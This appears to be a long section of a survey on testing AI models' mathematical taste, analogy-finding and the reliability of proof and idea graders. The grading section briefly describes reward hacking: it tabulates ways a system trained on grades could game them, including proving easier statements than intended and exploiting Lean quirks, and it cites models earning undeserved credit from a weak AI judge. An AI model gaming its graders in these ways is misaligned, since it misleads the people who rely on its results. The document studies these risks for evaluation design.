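| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved measures clearly beat the hand-coded ones, especially when the program started from arithmetic. The differences between FunSearch and EvoAbstract mean little, since EvoAbstract's score of 24.0 has a standard deviation of 10.5. One of the weak baselines, "novelty", may also be weaker than it should be, because its formula as printed gives the highest scores to concepts that share their examples with many others, which is the opposite of what HR rewards.

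The comparison favors the evolved measures, because evolution selected them for reaching items on the same list that the final scores use. HR's measures were not selected this way. Evolving a measure on number theory and then scoring it on the other number system would show whether it generalizes. Even the best average is only 13% of the list. The program had trouble finding the listed conjectures, and when it did reach the primes, its network had usually grown so large that it could do little with them.

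A reward for rediscovery can show that a measure leads towards concepts that people decided to keep, which is useful because almost every path through FERMAT leads to junk. But, like a comparison with a hidden theorem, the reward gives no credit for good ideas that aren't on the list of concepts to rediscover.

### Do models find the same problems interesting?

Another way to test a model's taste is to compare its ratings with people's. For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues recruited 63 people with college mathematics experience through a crowdsourcing site. Each person spent at least a minute on each of ten problems, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The full set of 18 problems included eight from American school competitions, a variant of each, and two controls. Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

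The models' average ratings agreed quite well with people's, with squared correlations from 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. When the researchers split the people into two halves and compared those, the squared correlation was 0.72. However, one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", and a model could gain some agreement just by rating it as dull.

The models matched the spread of the human ratings less well. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings as the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model to the human ratings, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points away, and the furthest, OpenAI's o3, was 21.9 points away. Pooling four models, three from Mistral plus o3, reduced the distance to 9.1 points.

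This difference doesn't show that the models have bad taste. The human ratings came from 63 people with different tastes, while each model's ratings came from one system answering repeatedly. One mathematician who rated a problem 20 times would also give a narrow range of answers. The result is still a good reason not to use a single model's ratings in place of a whole community's.

The models' reasons are more worrying. Interest and difficulty had an average squared correlation of 0.47 for individual participants but at least 0.9 for the reasoning models, so those models came close to treating "hard" and "interesting" as the same thing. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, matter to them. For every factor, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very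 important". Most models chose only one or two options even when asked repeatedly, and only two Mistral models came close to the human pattern.

Agreement between human and model ratings also fell when models wrote the problems. After the researchers removed the invalid problems, new participants rated the rest at around 60 out of 100. The model whose ratings best matched theirs had a correlation of only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. This is the weakest result in the study, and the one that matters most if models are to choose among their own ideas.

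None of the participants was rating research. OpenConjecture, a collection that began in 2026 with 890 unproved conjectures from recent preprints, uses GPT-5-mini to score each conjecture for interest and for how easy it would be to settle. The model tends to score conjectures in representation theory high on both, and to rate those in algebraic topology as interesting but hard. OpenConjecture's creators say it isn't clear whether this reflects the two fields or the model's biases. The scores may still be useful for sorting a long list, but they can't serve as the standard for testing another model's taste.

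### Whether interest has an answer key

Colton and colleagues view measures of interest as predictions, which implies that there is something to predict. Murmurations fit this view well, because nobody decided that the averages should form waves, and number theorists who studied them kept finding more. The waves were still there when Sutherland computed data for over a billion curves. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for them in modular forms, a related kind of function. Martin's *Variations on murmurations* (2025) lists further families in which they appear. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) notes that no proof of such a formula existed for elliptic curves themselves, so there is more to do.

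If interest is something to discover, a model's judgments of it can be checked, but only later. A tester could record which patterns a model picks today and count, in five years, how many led to new theorems or turned up in other fields. As with the Birch test, the result would depend on what experts happened to notice, so an equally deep pattern that nobody followed up would not be counted.

The computer scientist Mark Braverman takes the opposite position in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog. He argues that mathematical importance is a human judgement, not something like a physical constant. Every true theorem is equally true, and most have no direct use, so their significance comes from the value people assign to them. While hard proofs were scarce, mathematicians could often judge significance by difficulty. Now that machines can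 produce proofs easily, mathematicians have to make these judgements openly, and may change their minds. Braverman writes that if someone learned to make gold at noon, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when the price collapsed by dinner.

On this view, an answer key can only record what a particular group of people valued at a particular time. A model could usefully learn to predict their choices, but Braverman insists that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". Disagreeing with the key would not be a mistake in the way that a false proof is. The key would also go out of date whenever the community changed its mind, so a tester would have to name the raters, date their ratings and collect new ones regularly.

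Lee's reaction to the plot involved both kinds of judgement. Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and a tester can check that the averages contradicted this expectation without asking anyone's opinion. Whether the contradiction deserved years of work was partly a matter of taste. A test could therefore score a model's surprise against predictions that specialists wrote down before seeing the data, and report the model's agreement with their taste as a separate number.

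## Testing whether a model can find analogies that guide research

When mathematicians notice something they can't explain, they often look for a similar, better-understood phenomenon in another part of mathematics. They can use the analogy to guess what should be true, which definitions to try and which methods might carry over, but they still have to find a proof that works in the new setting.

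### Whole numbers and polynomials

In March 1940, while in a military prison for refusing to serve, the French mathematician André Weil sent his sister Simone, a philosopher, a fourteen-page letter. The letter, which appeared in English as *A 1940 Letter of André Weil on Analogy in Mathematics* (2005), describes a large analogy between three subjects. Number fields are the rational numbers and certain enlargements of them. Function fields over finite fields consist of polynomials, fractions of polynomials and related functions, with coefficients from a finite number system. Riemann surfaces are the curved surfaces on which algebraic functions of a complex variable are defined. *Weil’s Letter From Prison* explains that Weil thought of function fields over finite fields as a "bridge" or "Rosetta stone" between the other two.

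The simplest case in each subject gives an idea of the dictionary:

| | Whole numbers | Polynomials over a finite system | Polynomials with complex coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building blocks | Primes | Polynomials that don't factor | x − c, for each complex number c |
| Differentiation | No obvious equivalent | Possible, but some non-constant polynomials have derivative 0 | Works as usual |
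| Fermat's Last Theorem | True | False for some exponents | True |

Whole numbers and polynomials both allow division with remainder, and both factor in only one way. About x/ln x of the whole numbers up to x are prime. If the coefficients are 0 and 1, with arithmetic mod 2, there are 1,024 polynomials of degree 10. The analogous formula for polynomials predicts that about 1,024/10 ≈ 102 of them don't factor, and the true number is 99.

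The link to Riemann surfaces is less obvious. The elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x corresponds to a surface with one hole, like a ring doughnut. For a curve like this, the number of solutions modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p. Modulo 11, the limit is about 6.6, and there are 16 solutions, 5 more than 11. For surfaces with more holes, the limit grows in proportion to the number of holes, so the shape of the surface restricts the number of solutions modulo p. Weil proved a bound of this kind for all curves, and Kavli IPMU News (2016) describes how he later used the analogy to make a conjecture about equations in more variables.

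The analogy is also useful where it fails. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where a, b and c are polynomials with complex coefficients that share no factors and aren't all constant. Differentiating both sides and eliminating bⁿ⁻¹ gives

aⁿ⁻¹(ab′ − a′b) = cⁿ⁻¹(cb′ − c′b).

Since a and c share no factor, aⁿ⁻¹ must divide cb′ − c′b, whose degree is at most deg b + deg c − 1, so (n − 1) deg a ≤ deg b + deg c − 1. Corresponding inequalities hold for deg b and deg c. Adding all three gives (n − 1)D ≤ 2D − 3, where D is the sum of the three degrees. This is impossible when n is 3 or more, which proves Fermat's Last Theorem for these polynomials.

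The argument doesn't carry over to whole numbers because nobody knows how to differentiate them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for a closely related step. The theorem itself can also fail over a finite system. Modulo 3, x³ + 1³ = (x + 1)³, because the other terms of the expansion are multiples of 3. Someone who used Weil's dictionary without checking would have arrived at a false theorem.

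### Primes as random events

In the 1930s the mathematician Harald Cramér treated the primes as a lottery in which each number n is prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. In this model, the probability that n and n + 2 are both prime is about 1/(ln n)², and adding this up over all n below a million gives a prediction of about 6,247 pairs of twin primes. There are actually 8,169, so the prediction is 24% too low.

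The same reasoning also predicts about 6,247 pairs of primes that differ by 1. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. The lottery ignores divisibility, and G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already worked out how to correct for it in 1923. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of p with probability (1 − 1/p)². For n and n + 2 the true share is 1/2 when p = 2, and 1 − 2/p for every other prime. Dividing the true share by the independent one gives a correction for each prime:

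2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32.

The corrected prediction is 8,248, which is 1% too high. For primes that differ by 6, the correction at p = 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, because n and n + 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The formula therefore predicts twice as many pairs, about 16,500, and the actual number is about 16,400.

The analogy doesn't prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, but it makes predictions that anyone can check, and its first failure shows that it leaves out divisibility by small primes. This omission causes other errors too. If the lottery model were right, the interval of length (ln x)³ after x would contain very nearly (ln x)² primes once x is large enough. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that there are arbitrarily large x for which the true number differs from this by at least a fixed percentage. Using the model well therefore requires knowing which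 of its predictions to trust.

One possible test is to give a model one side of an analogy, withhold the results on the other side, and ask it to predict those results and state the conditions under which each prediction should fail. The tester can score numerical predictions by percentage error and yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score. Nobody seems to have run this test on analogies between mathematical theories. The most similar work is in the natural sciences. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) lists which objects correspond to each other in models' answers and in papers that discovered an analogy.

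The twin prime version would be a poor test because a model that has read about Hardy and Littlewood can quote 8,248 from memory. The tester could use a pattern of primes that nobody has counted before, but textbooks explain how to calculate the correction, so a right answer would only show that the model can apply a known analogy. Recent unpublished theorems would be better. An empty comparison, such as "both theories reveal a deep link between local and global", should score zero because it predicts nothing. A model could still score points for predictions that need no analogy, so the tester should also ask for predictions from a copy of the model that hasn't seen the other side of the analogy.

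### Borrowing a theorem and sharing a structure

Sometimes a model finds a theorem in a distant field that fills a gap in a proof. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (February 2026) gives an example about Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points when extra junctions are allowed. The proof required showing that a certain rearrangement of the points never makes the network longer. Google's Gemini identified that the rearrangement never increases the distance between two points, and applied Kirszbraun's theorem, which extends any such map to the whole of space without increasing distances. The extended map moves the junctions along with the points, so no connection gets longer.

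This was a success, and few people who work on networks would have thought of Kirszbraun's theorem. But it doesn't suggest that the theory of Steiner trees resembles the theory the theorem came from. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) has separate labels for these relations. One theorem is "applied in" another if its result is a step in the other's proof, and two theorems are "analogous" if they have the same formal structure in different settings. Anyone who labels two theorems "analogous" must be able to state the shared pattern in one sentence.

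Its example of an analogy is Hensel's lemma, about equations modulo powers of a prime, and the implicit function theorem from calculus. Both extend a known solution further, provided that a certain derivative isn't zero, and Newton's method for solving equations is behind a standard proof of each. To solve x² = 2, Newton's method replaces a guess x with

x − (x² − 2)/(2x).

Starting from 3, Newton's method for solving x² = 2 gives 11/6 and then 193/132. These are about 1.83 and 1.46, approaching √2 ≈ 1.41, but they also solve the equation modulo powers of 7. The starting guess works modulo 7, since 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. Modulo 49, the fraction 11/6 equals 10, because 6 × 10 leaves remainder 11, and 10² = 100 leaves remainder 2. Modulo 343, the fraction 193/132 equals 108, and 108² leaves remainder 2. Someone who has seen this will expect other facts about Newton's method to have counterparts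 modulo powers of 7, and will know to be careful where the derivative is zero.

Most of the encouraging evidence about AI and distant fields concerns models borrowing techniques from one field for use in another. In April 2026, *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language* (2026) reported that Gowers's group was studying whether models can make non-obvious connections between subfields. Gowers said that models struggled to apply what they had learned from one problem to another, but the article gives no test results. By October, OpenAI's model had used Sauer's trick on two problems where nobody had thought of using it. The same release included the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof drew on, called it "a surprising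 synthesis of well-known ideas."

Zador tried to measure this breadth in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. With Claude's help, Zador divided mathematics into 35 fields and sorted the steps of five Lean proofs among them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links between steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were the highest of the five. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, warns that the map comes from automatic analysis of the text and code. Even a perfect map would count borrowed theorems rather than analogies. A proof can use tools from a dozen fields without anyone seeing that two of them share a structure, and an analogy that helped somebody decide what to try may leave no trace in the finished code.

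### Recognising the same mathematics in other words

Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, tested whether search software can match statements that mean the same thing but use the vocabularies of different fields. Their benchmark, MELD, has 270 pairs of statements from nine pairs of fields, such as graph theory and linear algebra. They tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that related texts end up close together. In June 2026, the best existing model ranked the correct partner first among 539 candidates 25% of the time, and in the top ten 77% of the time. Although guessing would rank it first only about 0.2% of the time, the models still mostly grouped statements by field. Training on matched formal and informal statements raised the share ranked first from 25% to about 29%.

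These scores are for small search models and are weak evidence about systems such as Claude or GPT. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, which Ye and colleagues then reviewed and edited, so large models can evidently translate graduate-level mathematics when the dictionary is already in textbooks. MELD doesn't test whether they can find a dictionary that nobody has written.

A model can also pass tests like this by learning how the test was written. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) shows this on another benchmark, where models must find a disguised version of a competition problem. A small model found 8% of the disguised problems at the easiest level. After training on pairs that another language model had written with the benchmark's published prompt, it found 62%. But its score on real duplicates, where the same problem was printed in two languages,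 fell from 85% to 66%. The same method more than tripled a model's score on MELD, but that model also got better at finding real duplicates, so most of the gain was genuine.

*Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) comes closer to what researchers need. It tests whether models can pick, from ten competition problems, the one that needs the same technique as a given problem, even if the two look completely different. It reports that models are biased towards problems that look similar. In competition mathematics, though, a good memory for standard techniques helps a great deal.

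Invented material makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets, where a model has to apply a rule such as "replace the last letter with its successor" to an order it has never seen. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) tested more distant analogies, from everyday objects and physical phenomena to patterns on a grid, and found in October that language models did clearly worse than people. Neither test requires advanced mathematics, so a model that is poor at grid puzzles might still know number theory well enough to see what the field has in common with geometry.

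### Giving the analogy to another solver

A useful analogy should help someone else. A tester could have a strong model write an analogy for each problem in a set, then compare how well a weaker solver does with the analogies and with control hints of the same length. This measures whether the analogies help, regardless of how impressive they sound.

Giving hints equal length is not enough, because a hint's content matters much more than its size. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model longer and longer parts of a worked solution, and on 68–75% of the problems the model sometimes failed with a longer part after succeeding with a shorter one. *H²R* (2026) split problems into stages and found that giving the model the answer to the stage just before the final question raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the answer to an earlier stage. An "analogy" that contains a late step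 of the proof would therefore look excellent. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) has a model rewrite its hints to leave out the final answer, but a hint that includes a key lemma can reveal just as much.

A better control would be the same analogy with its correspondences shuffled, so that primes match derivatives and points match remainders. This keeps the length, vocabulary and theorems the same. If the solver does as well with the shuffled version, the original analogy helped only by supplying useful keywords. The solver must also be unable to recall the solution, or the analogy may just remind it of a paper.

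The experiment closest to this is in *EULER* (Ren, 2026), which describes a system built on Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. The system tries to settle conjectures by translating them into another field, working there, and translating the result back. Ren calls each translation a bridge. The 120 test problems were recent conjectures, mostly from combinatorics. In one experiment, Ren independently varied whether the system received the bridge's description and theorems and whether it had access to a tool that works only in the other field. Input length and cost were the same in every condition. The table gives the number of problems solved, averaged over five runs.

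| | Ordinary tools | Tool from the other field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bridge | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Bridge | 8.0 | 12.8 |

Ren emphasises the 12.8 result and concludes that a bridge helps when it makes a new operation possible. That is plausible, but a tool for working in another field is hard to use without knowing how the problem translates, so part of the effect may come from the bridge explaining how to use the tool. For the hint test, the relevant comparison is 8.0 with bridges against 7.2 without them, both using ordinary tools. The difference is less than one problem in 120, about as much as the full system's results varied from run to run.

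Some of the bridges are also hardly analogies. One success concerned a conjecture about how long a sequence of group elements must be before some short selection from it adds up to zero. The "distant-domain" bridge gave each position in the sequence its own label, so that a program could check all 4,095 selections from a sequence of 12 elements, and the program found a counterexample. This was good work, but many programmers would have done the same without seeing any similarity between two theories.

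Bridges to distant fields did not help the system solve more problems. Direct attempts solved 8, bridges to neighbouring fields 9, and bridges to distant fields 8, whether the system chose the distant ones by their structure or at random. With so few successes, only a large difference would have been visible. Results were more encouraging for the system's judgement in a further experiment, which used a fixed pool of bridges that had passed basic checks. Choosing from the pool at random led to 8.6 solutions on average, and choosing by similarity of meaning led to 7.4. Ranking the bridges by what they would make possible, weighed against what they would lose or require, led to 12.8. Choosing the best bridge for each problem with hindsight would have given 17.2.

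Ren's team also measured how much leaked answers would have helped. Before the test, they had replaced 18 problems and blocked five approaches because the available material revealed something substantial about a solution. Restoring those problems and approaches raised the average from 12.8 to 14.9.

### Asking experts to rate analogies

Specialists could blindly rate analogies that are still too vague to predict anything, as Weil's partly was. No published experiment seems to have had mathematicians rate models' analogies between fields this way. They would need something definite to rate. *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) asks anyone who proposes a bridge between fields to name the things being compared in each, say how they match up, and explain how much of their structure the translation preserves. If a model can only name the things, it has compared only the fields'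 vocabularies.

Raters may also be too generous to remote comparisons. As *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes, mathematicians often prize results that link distant subfields, which few people know equally well. A rater who knows one subfield may accept claims about the other without checking them. Pairing specialists from both fields would help, as would including a few shuffled analogies. If the raters scored those just as highly, they would be judging fluency. A polished account of a link already in the literature would still pass unless a rater knew of it.

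### Asking where the analogy fails

In Ren's sample of 120 bridges to distant fields, 76 failed because an implication ran the wrong way, an assumption didn't hold, or a boundary case or the translation back went wrong. Only 13 failed because the other field offered no new operation, but this was the most common reason for failure among 120 bridges to neighbouring fields, with 31 cases. Finding such errors early therefore matters most for bridges to distant fields. The system drew nine false conclusions about the original conjectures without tests designed for bridges, and three with them.

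In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for breaks in seven models from four families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked the models to rewrite statements in the vocabulary of a neighbouring field. One pair of fields was vector spaces and modules. A module is like a vector space, except that its scalars needn't allow division, so they can be the integers.

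Some theorems survive the change. If P is a linear map for which doing it twice is the same as doing it once, any vector v splits as

v = Pv + (v − Pv),

where P sends the second part to zero. Nothing here requires division, so it is true for modules too. But every vector space has a basis, and many modules don't. Take the numbers 0 and 1 with addition modulo 2, and whole numbers as scalars. Twice 1 is 0, so 1 can't belong to a basis. A careful translation of this theorem must add that the scalars form a field, which the words "vector space" had implied.

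When the models translated into the more general vocabulary, 61% of their statements covered more objects than the original, and none covered fewer. In the opposite direction, 28% covered fewer and almost none covered more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models swap one field's words for the other's without working out which conditions the translated statement needs.

That conclusion is too harsh, because a more general statement isn't always a mistake. In 21 of the 45 translations that Wang and colleagues examined, leaving out the condition did no harm, and a mathematician might well prefer the more general theorem. In 12 others, the theorem is false without the condition. Claude Opus 5 kept it in 6 of those 12, and in only 2 of the other 33 translations. So it had some sense of when the condition mattered, but left it out of half the translations that needed it. When Wang and colleagues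 told it to state every condition the theorem needed, the number of translations with the right condition rose from 8 to 33 out of 37. It also added the condition more often when translating in the other direction, where the vocabulary already implied it. Redundant conditions are clumsy but don't make a theorem false, so the reminder helped in practice, but it didn't show that the model knew which conditions were necessary.

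The prompt asked the models for a translation and didn't ask them to look for a break. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes similar mistakes in everyday research, where a model applies a theorem in a setting it doesn't cover and surrounds the error with so much sensible mathematics that finding it takes expertise.

A direct test would give a model a dictionary between two theories and a list of translated theorems, some true and some false. The model would have to identify the false ones and produce a counterexample for each. If counterexamples weren't required, it could just warn that "the analogy may break down in degenerate cases", which is true of nearly every analogy. A model could also recall famous failures, such as Fermat's Last Theorem modulo 3, so the test would need a dictionary that specialists had worked out but not yet published.

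## Who grades the work, and how far the grades can be trusted

Nobody has an answer key for whether a conjecture is interesting or an analogy is deep, so a test of either depends on its graders. The options are a proof checker such as Lean, a panel of experts, a language model, and later use by other mathematicians. The choice of grader matters even more when developers train a model on the grades, because the model may learn to raise its grade without getting better at mathematics.

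| Grader | What it can certify | Main cost | How a system trained on its grades could game them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | That a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Expert time to compare the formal statement with the intended one | Proving a statement that is easier than the intended one |
| Expert panel | That a readable proof is probably correct, and what specialists currently find new or interesting | Hours or days of expert time per item | Persuasive writing, or claims too remote for the panel to check |
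| AI judge | Only what comparisons with experts have shown it can judge | Little per item, plus those comparisons | Wording the judge likes and errors it misses |
| Later use | That other people found the work useful | Years of waiting | Producing the follow-up work itself |

Proof checkers give the most reliable grades, but they can establish only that a theorem is true, not that it is new or worth having. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages, alongside 17 million lines of Lean. Checking the code established that the theorem is true.

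The checker also does not verify that the formal statement matches the intended one. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a provable statement even though the one they intended is false. A system rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit such slips, especially if it also writes the statements. An independent person should therefore write or audit the statements.

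Experts can judge more, but grading takes them a long time. Refereeing First Proof's second round took two days, according to Harvard FAS, which works out to about a day and a half of one expert's time per solution. Textbook-level mathematics takes less time. For *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' solutions to 272 university problems, or about 45 minutes per solution. Experience with human mistakes may not help experts much when they grade AI proofs. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI proofs contain errors that nobody who understood the terminology would make.

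### How much two experts agree

Suppose two experts label 100 conjectures as interesting or not. Both call the same 20 interesting and the same 50 uninteresting. They disagree on the other 30, and each expert calls 15 of those interesting.

They agree on 70%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each expert calls 35% of the conjectures interesting. If they chose independently, they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

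κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa also depends on how rare interesting conjectures are. If the experts had agreed on only 5 interesting conjectures and 65 uninteresting ones, and again split evenly on the other 30, they would still agree on 70%, but kappa would be about 0.06. Programs that generate conjectures produce mostly dull ones, so raw agreement can be high even when the grading is nearly random.

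Real experts can agree even less than the two in the example. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed researchers' ratings of 98 ideas for research on language models. On a ten-point scale for novelty, two reviewers of the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point 49.1% of the time. Unrelated scores with about the same spread would match roughly 16% of the time and come within one point roughly 44% of the time.

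Mathematicians might judge novelty more reliably, because they can search the literature for a precisely stated theorem. There is less reason to expect them to agree on how interesting a theorem is, since the Olympiad contestants in *A Matter of Interest* disagreed about every factor that might make a problem appealing.

### What more graders can fix

Averaging several graders reduces the effect of individual quirks. If r is the correlation between two single graders, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders:

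r_k = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the expected correlation between the panel's average and the average of another panel of the same size. In the first example, the correlation between the two experts is also 0.34, because they use the label "interesting" equally often.

| Graders | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.90 |

Four graders are much better than one, but a reliability of 0.9 requires 18 graders, and a small field may not have that many specialists available.

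The formula also counts a shared bias as agreement. Suppose half of the variation the graders have in common reflects the quality of the conjectures, and the other half reflects an unrelated liking for fashionable topics. As the panel grows, its reliability approaches 1, but its correlation with quality cannot exceed √½ ≈ 0.71. Beyond a certain point, adding one grader with different habits helps more than adding ten who resemble the existing panel.

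Likewise, asking one AI model for many verdicts removes random variation in its answers, but all the answers still share the model's biases.

### How reliable AI judges are

AI judges can be too generous to proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that four of the judges they tested gave average grades above the experts' by up to 0.18 to 0.36, depending on the judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most generous, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the solutions, while the experts passed 67.7%. Some judges rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory proofs, the AI judge seemed to struggle to detect subtle errors in definitions. That would be a serious weakness in a grader of conjectures, because a small change in a definition can make a hard conjecture trivial.

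AI judges are not always at fault when they disagree with a human grader. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that AI judges and a human grader disagreed on whether to pass 121 of 1,000 proofs. When a stronger model graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the judges on 18. The human had given 4 or 5 points to many of the disputed proofs, but the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round up or down.

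Models have found novelty harder to judge. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from machine-learning papers that conference reviewers had scored for novelty. They asked seven models to score the ideas in a test set from 1 to 5 and explain their scores. The explanations closely resembled the reviewers' reasons, but the scores were poor. The best model, GPT-5, got 17.2 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that weights the five levels equally, while random guessing would get about 18. Every model's scores were off by at least 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a good reason not to trust a verdict just because its explanation sounds right.

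A small change in the question can also reverse the answer. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper that reviewers had praised as original, and a language model had written the other in a single pass. One prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs, so at least one verdict on each of those pairs was wrong. A computer science professor spent about five hours checking 30 pairs, 25 of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

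Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little. In one case a judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, then reversed that verdict when given papers that presented each concept separately. A judge of mathematics that made this mistake would undervalue work like the cap-set proof.

Newer AI judges may do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), experts rated 72 research ideas from 12 domains. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every dimension except soundness. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between AI judges and experts on the novelty of 98 ideas, about the same as its estimate for human reviewers. But the margin of error was so wide that the AI judges could be much better or much worse than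 people.

An AI judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other, although *Navigating Ideation Space* treats agreement between experts as the upper limit. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.57, a judge that measured exactly what they have in common, with no random error, would correlate with each of them at √0.57 ≈ 0.75. A judge at 0.59 is therefore about as good as one more expert, which is useful but well below the maximum of 0.75.

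An AI grader may also agree with experts for bad reasons, such as a shared preference for confident prose, and training can make this worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on medical tasks, models trained against a weak AI grader increasingly earned undeserved credit. Testers should therefore use a different grader from the one used in training. Models should never grade the novelty of their own work, as they did in Jenne and colleagues' experiment.

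### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

The best-known comparison of AI and human research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), comes from outside mathematics. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea about prompting language models, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas and ranked them to pick its 49. Seventy-nine reviewers, who didn't know each idea's source, rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84.

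The comparison gave the AI an advantage. The AI had produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, although only about 200 were distinct, while most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked their own idea in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was not among their best. The reviewers also agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

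In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. New reviewers then rated the results without knowing whose ideas they were.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty, AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

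The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas ended up ahead, but their lead was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The AI's ranking process may have selected ideas that looked good on paper, which would explain why their scores started high and then fell more.

The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether anyone had it before. The second group of reviewers saw more detail, but they also saw how well the idea had worked, which may have influenced their ratings.

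Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. But the design would suit mathematics very well. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the work and the reviews cost roughly $120,000, whereas an AI system can often try to settle a conjecture for a few dollars. A tester could have experts rate a set of conjectures, run several strong systems on them, and ask new experts to rate them again after seeing the results. The scoring would have to change, because a false conjecture can still lead to a good theorem, while a method that doesn't work has mostly failed.

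### Ideas that nobody was going to have

Graders may agree because they share the habits of their field. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas. One model learned which ideas tend to appear in the same paper, and another learned which combinations suit the people working in the field. Artiles and colleagues then searched for combinations that the first model rated plausible and the second rated unlikely to occur to anyone.

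To test this, they repeated the training using only papers from before 2025 and ranked 1,143,135 combinations of three ideas. When they ranked by plausibility alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, 36 times as many as chance would give. Only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three ideas. When they also gave some weight to unlikeliness, the total fell to 453 but the number of new combinations rose to 40, about three times what chance would give.

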